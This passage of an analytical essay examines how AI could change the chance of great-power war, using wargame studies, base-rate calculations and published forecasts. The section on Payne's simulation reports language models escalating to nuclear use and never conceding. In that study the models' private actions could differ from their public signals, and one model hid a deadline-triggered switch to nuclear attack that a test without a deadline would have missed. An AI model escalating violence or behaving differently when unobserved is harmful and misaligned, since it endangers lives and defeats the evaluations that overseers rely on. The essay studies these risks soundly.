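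They conclude that the United States should use AI to support "mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience". They expect the advantage to go to the side that reorganises best, which may not be the side with the cleverest algorithms. *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* (Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that the Pentagon has to become more agile and innovative. This agrees with Biddle's evidence that how armies use their weapons matters as much as the weapons do. The four findings are reasoned predictions, and no war between two armies that both use advanced AI has yet tested them.

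### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

AI may also affect leaders' decisions. The Pentagon has quarrelled with Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, about how far a supplier can restrict military use. According to CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), the Pentagon believes it needs the most capable models without such restrictions, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned of weapons that would choose by themselves whom to kill.

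Nuclear decisions are the most dangerous ones a leader could discuss with an AI. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear-armed superpowers. Each pair played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

In each turn, a model first assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models received descriptions of the actions but not the scores Payne used to rank their severity. To imitate accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced an action with a more severe one and told only the side that had made the move.

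Each model appeared 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself. The table shows how often it reached each level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes, or went further | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 (86%) | 9 (64%) | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 (79%) | 4 (29%) | 1 (7%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 (64%) | 5 (36%) | 2 (14%) |

Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2 twice chose a less severe nuclear option, which the accident rule then raised to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included signals as well as actual use.

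GPT-5.2 seemed to behave very differently when games had deadlines. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of six appearances in games without a deadline, and in all eight appearances in games with one. In one game it was restrained for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear attack just before the end. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios could have contributed.

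The number of games is also small. Payne describes all-out war as a line that Claude would not cross, but a model that chose all-out war 19% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of avoiding it 14 times in a row. The instructions may have influenced the results as well. Payne told the models what sort of leader they were playing and described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, which may partly explain Gemini's remarks about using its unpredictable reputation as a tool.

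Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object to substituting such experiments for wargames. In their view, wargames are for studying how people make decisions under pressure, and the discussion afterwards is often as valuable as the result. Games between language models provide evidence about the models but little about how a president would behave, and Payne agrees that they cannot reveal the flaws in human decisions.

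Panda and Reddie suspect that the models escalate because of their training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence requires it. The private discussions in which officials admit their doubts rarely become training data. This explanation is plausible but can't be complete, since GPT-5.2 was presumably trained on the same books and was very restrained until it faced a deadline.

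Their objection is right about leaders, but the experiment is still useful because language models' habits could affect human decisions if officials ask the models for advice. Payne cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. However, advising a leader is a different task from playing one, and a model has nothing at stake in a game, while a leader who starts a nuclear war may lose the country. Panda and Reddie would rather use language models to write scenarios, suggest what an opponent might do and search the notes from human games for patterns.

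### What military automation depends on

In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay (2023) argues that AI works well in business because of conditions that war tends to destroy. He divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Machine learning makes prediction easier, but it needs good data to learn from, and someone still has to judge what matters. For example, a forecast can give the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella also depends on how much you mind getting wet.

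Lindsay compares war with eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell think make a task suitable for machine learning, such as clear goals, plenty of examples and slow change. A taxi app meets the first two of these because its owners agree on what a successful journey looks like and have records of a huge number of them. Lindsay finds all eight conditions hard to apply to war, although armies do tolerate some error. Wars are rare, the enemy tries to deceive you, and governments often disagree about what they are fighting for. If AI made war faster, as many people expect, the condition about slow change would be even harder to meet.

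His main historical example is the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned in 1985 from a panel advising on software for President Reagan's proposed missile defence system. Parnas argued that military software becomes reliable only when people repair it in use. The US Navy had flown programmers to its ships by helicopter to make such repairs. Missile defence software would have to work the first time, in a war lasting 30 to 90 minutes, against missiles and decoys that nobody had been able to test it on.

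Lindsay therefore expects AI to be most useful in the parts of military work that resemble office work, such as logistics, personnel, medicine and intelligence analysis. He thinks it will make armies more dependent on people, who will have to collect data, fix systems and argue about what to do with the results. The enemy will try to corrupt the data or fight in ways the software has not encountered. INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* also predicts that control over the conditions in which people make decisions will matter more than better sensors or faster weapons.

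He also thinks that robots could make wars longer. In many theories of war, fighting reveals how much each side is willing to suffer, but an army of robots risks few lives, so it reveals little. Its opponent may attack civilians or keep fighting to find out how much the robots' owner can bear.

The recent uses of AI mostly fit Lindsay's argument. The software in a Ukrainian drone does a narrow job after a person has chosen the target. In Iran, AI helped with intelligence and planning, which are largely office work. Even the reports about Lavender fit in one respect, since Israel had years of surveillance data on the people of Gaza. An army invading an unfamiliar country would not have such data.

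More capable systems could loosen some of these limits. Lindsay wrote that all the AI then getting much attention was a form of automated prediction. Foreign Policy now expects armed forces to adopt AI agents, which carry out tasks themselves, for logistics, maintenance and offensive cyber operations within a few years. In *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) go further, saying that AI will reshape the balance of power among nations. They work for OpenAI, which sells such systems, though they also interviewed senior national security leaders.

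The shortage of data is probably the easiest limit to reduce. A long war produces data, and Ukraine has collected millions of hours of drone video. Language models also apply general knowledge to situations they have no specific examples of. Payne's models had no record of a war between two nuclear-armed superpowers to learn from, yet in games without a deadline, Claude's predictions of its opponent's next move were off by an average of only 85 points on a scale that reached 1,000. But when GPT-5.2 changed its behaviour near a deadline, its opponents failed to predict the change, which is the sort of surprise Lindsay expects from an intelligent enemy.

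Greater capability helps less with the problem of judgment. A model can recommend whether to risk a city to save an ally, but data cannot settle how much the ally is worth, and ministers who disagree about that will disagree about the recommendation. Parnas's problem of testing also remains, because armed forces can test an AI adviser for nuclear crises only in simulations. A test without a deadline would have made GPT-5.2 look much safer than it was.

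## What chance of war does history suggest, and how far could AI move it?

To quantify how much AI might raise or lower the chance of war, we need an estimate of the risk without AI and a guess at how much AI would multiply it. The risk without AI is already hard to estimate, because the record since 1945 is consistent with either a large fall in the risk of great-power war or, as Clauset's test of the long peace found, no fall at all.

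### Clare's two hypotheses

In 2022 Stephen Clare, who had studied great-power conflict for the charity Founders Pledge, handled this uncertainty by giving some weight to both possibilities. Under "constant risk", the chance of major war did not change in 1945, and Braumoeller's long-run rate of two major wars per century, or 2% a year, still applies. Under "durable peace", such wars became much rarer after 1945, whether because of nuclear weapons, trade, democracy, international institutions or some mixture.

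If the constant-risk hypothesis is correct, the chance of no great-power war in the 77 years from 1945 to 2022 was 0.98<sup>77</sup>, or about 21%, which would be lucky but not astonishing. Setting aside how long the peace had lasted but using everything else he knew about the modern world, Clare gave constant risk a 65% probability and durable peace 35%, mainly because there is still no world government to keep states from fighting. After he took the 77 years of peace into account, his probabilities reversed to 35% for constant risk and 65% for durable peace.

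These weights reveal how safe a durable peace would have to be. For 65:35 to become 35:65, the long peace must be about 3.4 times as probable under durable peace as under constant risk, because (65/35)² ≈ 3.4. The chance of 77 peaceful years under durable peace is therefore about 3.4 × 21%, or 73%. A yearly risk of about 0.4% produces that figure, and it matches Clare's assumption that durable peace cuts the old risk by 80%. In full, the updated weight on constant risk is:

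0.65 × 0.98<sup>77</sup> ÷ (0.65 × 0.98<sup>77</sup> + 0.35 × 0.996<sup>77</sup>) ≈ 35%

The chance of at least one great-power war over the next 77 years is 79% assuming constant risk and 27% assuming durable peace. Clare weights these assumptions at 35% and 65%, respectively, to estimate a 45% chance by 2100.

When Clare varied his starting weights, the estimate stayed between 35% and 55%. The last two rows of the table vary how much durable peace reduces the risk, which he could only guess, and the estimate changes more.

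| Assumption | Updated weight on constant risk | Chance of war by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Clare's own figures | 35% | 45% |
| Start with 80% on constant risk | 53% | 55% |
| Start with 40% on constant risk | 16% | 35% |
| 1.5 wars per century before 1945, not 2 | 42% | 41% |
| Durable peace cuts the risk by only half | 46% | 65% |
| Durable peace cuts the risk by 95% | 30% | 29% |

The figure of 1.5 wars per century comes from *Great power war*, Clare's later profile of the problem for the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours. It is the average of seven studies, and Clare is right that it makes little difference. The size of the reduction matters much more, but eighty years without a war is too short a period to establish it. Such a peace would be unsurprising whether the risk was 0.1% or 1% a year.

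### Does Korea count?

Clare describes the Korean War as the last great-power war. But his calculation uses zero wars since 1945. If Korea is one event and the two yearly risks stay the same, the chance of exactly one war in 77 years is:

Constant risk: 77 × 0.02 × 0.98<sup>76</sup> ≈ 33%

Durable peace: 77 × 0.004 × 0.996<sup>76</sup> ≈ 23%

The record now fits constant risk better, so the weight on constant risk rises from 65% to about 73%, instead of falling to 35%. The chance of a great-power war by 2100 rises from 45% to about 65%. A single war from more than seventy years ago changes the estimate more than either of the changes Clare made to his starting weights.

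80,000 Hours defines a great-power war as one with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year and at least one of the United States, China, Russia or India on each side. China and India fought a war of that size in 1962, although it is debatable whether India was a great power then. Counting that war as a second event since 1945 would move the estimate further, putting the weight on constant risk at about 93% and the chance of war by 2100 at about 75%.

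However, adding these wars without recalculating the 2% rate compares different kinds of war. That rate comes largely from Jack Levy's count of ten "general wars" in five centuries. He defined a general war as one that involves at least two-thirds of the great powers and causes more than 1,000 battle deaths per million people. The world wars meet this definition, but scholars do not usually count Korea as a general war, and the border war of 1962 clearly wasn't one.

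If the test counts Korea, a fair comparison needs an older rate that also counts wars like it. The list Fearon used has four wars between great powers from 1815 to 1913, or about 4% a year. Suppose constant risk means that rate continued, and durable peace again means an 80% cut, to 0.8%. One war in 77 years would then leave a 43% probability that the risk stayed constant. Korea no longer looks like evidence that nothing changed, since the old rate would have produced about three such wars. But the chance of at least one more by 2100 is about 68%, because this kind of war was more common to begin with.

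So 45% is a reasonable estimate of the chance of a general war, given Clare's other assumptions. But he presented it as the chance of any direct conflict between great powers, which is probably higher.

### What other forecasters expect

80,000 Hours puts the chance of a great-power war before 2050 at about 30%. Weighting the two hypotheses as Clare does gives 22%. The higher figure allows for recent developments that a long-run average leaves out, such as worsening relations between the United States and China, the war in Ukraine, and the 2020 fighting on the border between China and India. Adjusting for these is sensible in principle, because both of Clare's hypotheses treat every year since 1945 as equally dangerous, and the risk of war was obviously higher in October 1962 than in 1995.

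The profile also says that the 22% figure is consistent with a 20% forecast on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, but the two figures are for different events. The 22% is for any great-power war, while the Metaculus forecast is for a third world war, which must kill more than ten million people and involve countries with over 30% of the world's output or over half its population. If both figures were right, nearly every great-power war would have to become a world war.

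The Metaculus forecast has been fairly stable. *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) recorded a rise from 20% to 22% in the weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Metaculus' *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?* showed 25% in June 2026 and 22% again in September. Because less time is left before 2050, the same forecast now implies a higher annual risk, about 1.1% compared with about 0.9% in April 2022. Metaculus users have listed the approach of AGI, rising military budgets and a possible war over Taiwan as reasons for concern, so nobody can tell how much of the increase is due to AI.

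Another question on the site shows how much the answer can depend on definitions. Barnett (2020), in *When will be the next "Great Power" war?*, asked when two of the world's ten biggest military spenders would next be at war. The question closed in April 2024 with that month as the answer, although no war between traditional great powers had broken out. The likely reason is that Russia's invasion had raised Ukraine's military spending enough to put it in the top ten, so the existing war met the definition. SIPRI (2025), a Stockholm institute that tracks military budgets, ranks Ukraine eighth in 2024, with spending equal to 34% of its GDP.

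Five members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group, also responded to Clare's estimate. They put the chance of a great-power conflict this century at 23.5%, about half his figure. Oddly, they gave a higher chance, 25%, to a war at least as bad as the Second World War, though they were unsure whether that question covered only wars between great powers.

The table converts these forecasts, and three more from Metaculus, into the constant yearly risk that would produce each of them.

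| Forecaster | Event | Chance | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clare in 2022 | Great-power war by 2100 | 45% | 0.8% |
| Samotsvety members | Great-power war by 2100 | 23.5% | 0.3% |
| 80,000 Hours | Great-power war before 2050 | 30% | 1.3% |
| Metaculus | World war with over ten million deaths before 2050 | 22% | 1.1% |
| Metaculus, on Barnett's page | World war killing at least 0.5% of humanity before 2151 | 60% | 0.7% |
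| Metaculus, on the question that replaced Barnett's | War between great powers, on a broad definition | 50% by April 2045 | About 3.5% |
| Metaculus, on the question in the next paragraph | War between the United States and Russia before 2050 | 10% | 0.4% |

The highest yearly risk in the table is about ten times the lowest. The highest comes from only 19 forecasters and uses a broad definition, under which a country can qualify by its population, its economy or a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. The last row comes from Stevens (2021), *Will there be a US-Russia war before 2050?*, where the forecast fell from 20% in June 2023 to 10% in October 2025, while the war in Ukraine continued. A forecast that changes so much in that time isn't very reliable.

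Forecasts for separate pairs of countries provide a check on the totals. According to 80,000 Hours, in June 2023 Metaculus gave a 17% chance of war between the United States and China before 2035, and 19% for China and India. Together with the 20% for the United States and Russia, these imply a 46% chance of at least one war if the three risks are independent. If the wars would all happen together or not at all, the chance is 20%. The profile's 30% estimate falls between the two.

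Surveys of experts give more alarming results, but these are harder to turn into probabilities. In Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2036* (2026), 40% of respondents expected another world war within ten years, the same share as in Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2035* (2025). Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* lists 447 respondents from 72 countries, about half of them American. The share of respondents who expect a war can differ from the average probability they would give it. If 40% thought the chance was 55% and the rest thought it was 5%, their average estimate would be 25%.

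A United Nations survey of about 1,300 people in early 2026 has a similar problem. *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that 36% of respondents expected a significant share of humanity to feel the effects of a large-scale war within a year, and 76% within seven years. Those effects could include higher fuel prices as well as bombs. The UN's report cautions that its rankings measure perceptions of risk.

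### AI as a multiplier

The simplest way to account for AI is to multiply both of Clare's yearly risks by the same number and keep his updated weights of 35% and 65%. The table gives the resulting chance of a great-power war within ten years.

| Effect of AI on the yearly risk | If constant risk is correct | If durable peace is correct | With Clare's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five times as high | 65% | 18% | 35% |
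| Doubled | 34% | 8% | 17% |
| Unchanged | 18% | 4% | 9% |
| Halved | 10% | 2% | 5% |
| One-fifth as high | 4% | 1% | 2% |

Even without AI, the ten-year chance of war is more than four times as high under constant risk as under durable peace, so the old dispute about 1945 matters more here than whether AI doubles the risk. The effect of a doubling also depends on which view is right. It adds about 15 percentage points to the ten-year chance under constant risk and about four under durable peace.

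A doubling is about what would happen if AI undid whatever has kept the peace since 1945, for instance by making nuclear retaliation unreliable, and the risk returned to 2% a year. That would be a fivefold increase under durable peace and no change under constant risk, where there was no special peace to undo. With Clare's weights, the ten-year chance would rise from 9% to 18%. AI could raise it further only by making great-power war more frequent than it was before nuclear weapons, at least for a while.

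A short dangerous period could raise the chance of war over a decade more than a permanent doubling of the risk would. If AI raised the risk tenfold for two years, while governments feared that a rival was about to gain a permanent lead, and the risk then returned to its old level, the ten-year chance of war would be about 23%.

Accounting for AI raises the estimated chance of war somewhat, even if we don't know whether it will make war more or less likely. The table of seven technologies suggested a 22% chance that a new one changes how often states fight. If such a change is equally likely to double or halve the risk, the ten-year chance of war rises only from 8.9% to 9.3%. If it is equally likely to multiply or divide the risk by five, the chance rises to 11%. The estimate rises in both cases because multiplying a 9% risk adds more than dividing it by the same number takes away.

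There is very little direct evidence on what forecasters think the multiplier is. Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will there have been a World War III?* stood at 10% in October 2024, with 36 forecasters. This is compatible with AGI doubling the risk, having no effect, or even reducing it slightly, because the wording appears to include a world war that begins before AGI. At an ordinary risk of 1.1% a year, the chance over five years is about 5%, so 10% would imply a doubling if the question covered only the five years after AGI. But if AGI arrived eight years after the forecast, the question would cover thirteen years, and the ordinary risk alone would be about 13%.

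All these figures are about whether a war happens, not how large it would be. 80,000 Hours points out that if nuclear weapons made great-power war ten times less likely but ten times as deadly, the expected number of deaths would not change. Clare thinks both factors may be roughly that large and says he does not know which is larger. Even if AI did not change the chance of war, it could make matters worse by helping a war spread faster than governments could stop it.

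The record of past wars is little help in judging how bad the worst war could be. In Braumoeller's statistical model, any war has at least a 1 in 3,300 chance of killing everyone. At fifty wars per century, that is about 1.5% over the next hundred years. Clare considers this too high because it extrapolates to a war more than 100 times as large as the Second World War, and because almost any government would want to stop well before a war grew that large. Other curves fit the deadliest years since 1816 about equally well but put the yearly chance of extinction anywhere from zero to 16%, so a good fit to past wars doesn't make an estimate of extinction risk reliable.

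### How long would it take to notice?

Suppose the risk of great-power war was 1% a year and AI has doubled it. A statistician who knew the old rate exactly would need close to 900 years of data to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. Over that period, there would be about nine wars on average at the old rate and eighteen at the new one. Even an increase from 1% to 10% a year would take about thirty years to detect, and two or more great-power wars would probably happen in that time.

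People can change their minds before a significance test would detect a change in risk, but not much sooner. Someone might think it equally likely that the annual risk of a great-power war is still 1% or has doubled to 2%. After ten years without such a war, they should put the chance of a doubling at 47%. If one war broke out during those ten years, they should raise it only to 65%. It would take 290 years without a great-power war to lower the chance of a doubling to 5%.

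This result is a problem for anyone who hopes to introduce AI cautiously and watch what happens. A peaceful 2030s would be very weak evidence that AI is safe, just as the first decade after Hiroshima would have proved little about nuclear weapons even if the Korean War had not happened.

Smaller conflicts are more frequent, so we would notice a change in their rate sooner, but they are not a reliable substitute for major wars. The Uppsala count doubled in 2025, with no sign that AI was responsible. If the stability-instability paradox is right, small conflicts could increase as major wars declined.

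### From nuclear weapons to AI

It will take a long time to see whether AI changes how often great powers fight, so people look to the past, and nuclear weapons are the obvious precedent. The usual argument is that nuclear weapons changed how often great powers fight, AI resembles them in the ways that matter, and so AI will change it too. Some people use this to argue that AI will frighten states into peace. Others counter that many people expected nuclear weapons to transform international politics, yet rivalry, arms races and limited wars continued.

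There are several good reasons to expect that AI will not much change the chance of war. States still arm themselves because nobody else will protect them, and they still quarrel over territory and status. Rivals usually copy or counter a new weapon. Most of the earlier technologies had no clear effect on how often states went to war, even when they transformed the fighting. And if the risk of general war has been constant, then railways, aircraft and the hydrogen bomb did not change it, which would be a reason to expect that AI will not either.

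This last argument is weaker than it seems. By Fearon's count, the rate of wars between great powers fell by about 70% after Napoleon, so it has changed before, even if a new weapon was not the main reason. A long-run average of two general wars per century can also hide violent periods offset by quiet ones, so the average could stay the same even if the next fifty years resembled 1910 to 1950.

AI might break the historical pattern because it could change two conditions that every period in the record shared and that nuclear weapons left in place. Clare's argument for constant risk relies partly on states being led by people, who make mistakes, take gambles and care about honour. Governments might hand some of their leaders' decisions to AI, or start to follow its advice. Economies have also grown by a few per cent a year at most for nearly all of modern history, which limited how quickly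 one great power could overtake another. 80,000 Hours warns that AI able to do most human jobs could speed up growth more than ever before, which might tempt a rival to attack first.

The argument for a break from the historical pattern depends on AI developing in particular ways. Governments may keep control of decisions about war, and faster growth may be slow to produce more military power. These conditions could change but have not yet done so. The base rate assumes that they will continue, so evidence that one of them is about to fail would be a reason to rely less on the base rate.

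The nuclear precedent gives little support to either case, because we don't know whether, or how much, nuclear weapons changed the risk of war. On Clare's weights, there is a 35% chance that the risk of great-power war did not fall after 1945. If it did fall, nuclear weapons are only one of several explanations, along with trade and democracy. Comparing rival pairs before and after both had the bomb makes it more likely than not that nuclear weapons had a real effect, but the comparison relies heavily on India and Pakistan.

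If nuclear weapons certainly made war rarer, which is a generous assumption, and no other technology is known to have changed how often great powers fight, then history offers one success in one case. Laplace's rule of succession then gives a two in three chance that the next technology to change how often they fight will also make war rarer. If there is only an even chance that nuclear weapons had this effect, and no precedent otherwise, the figure falls to 58%, barely better than a coin toss. These estimates apply to AI only if it changes the frequency of war.

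The nuclear precedent is also a poor guide to the size of any effect from AI. Clare's 80% reduction is a guess about a single case, and a reduction of 50% or 95% would fit nearly as well. The figure also may not carry over to AI, which may work differently or have the opposite effect.

It is reasonable to think that the period when states are still adjusting to a new weapon is especially dangerous, which would matter a great deal for AI because it is at an early stage now. Fearon's model of shifting power supports this idea better than the dates of nuclear-era conflicts do. In 1950, only two states had nuclear weapons and neither could be sure of retaliating, a very different situation from 1980. The Korean War began five years after Hiroshima and the Cuban crisis came twelve years after that, so both may have happened while states were still adjusting. But if one war had been equally likely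 to begin in any year from 1945 to 2025, there would still have been a 22% chance of it beginning in the first eighteen years, up to and including the year of the Cuban crisis.

### When should an argument override a base rate?

Somebody can always describe a mechanism by which nuclear weapons or AI will be different from earlier technologies. Whether to believe them depends on how often similar arguments have been right. If the base rate for technologies changing the frequency of war is 22%, the odds that AI will change it are 2 to 7. If convincing arguments for such a change are three times as common for technologies that do change it as for technologies that don't, then by Bayes' rule hearing one raises the odds to 6 to 7, or a 46% chance. If people have made equally convincing arguments about every major weapon, hearing another should not change the estimate.

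Convincing arguments are evidently easy to make, since the interwar predictions about bombing were convincing and wrong. Brodie's argument about the atomic bomb deserved more weight because he showed what had changed with arithmetic that anyone could check without waiting for a war.

A mechanism should outweigh the base rate when it identifies a cause that kept the rate of war at its past level, when there is separate evidence that this cause is disappearing, and when it is clear in advance which observations would refute the mechanism. Few of the mechanisms proposed for AI meet this standard yet. The claim that robots will tempt governments into war is plausible in theory but has hardly any evidence behind it. The claim that a rival's lead in AI will provoke a preventive attack depends on what governments believe about a technology that doesn't exist yet, so for now it justifies only a modest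 adjustment to the base rate.

The claim that AI could undermine nuclear retaliation is easier to test. If lasting peace depends on each side being able to retaliate after a nuclear attack, the risk of war should stay near 0.4% a year while submarines and mobile missiles remain hard to find, and rise back towards 2% if they become easy to find. Reliable evidence that one navy could track all of another's missile submarines for months at a time would justify raising the estimate immediately, whereas confirming the increase by counting wars would take centuries.
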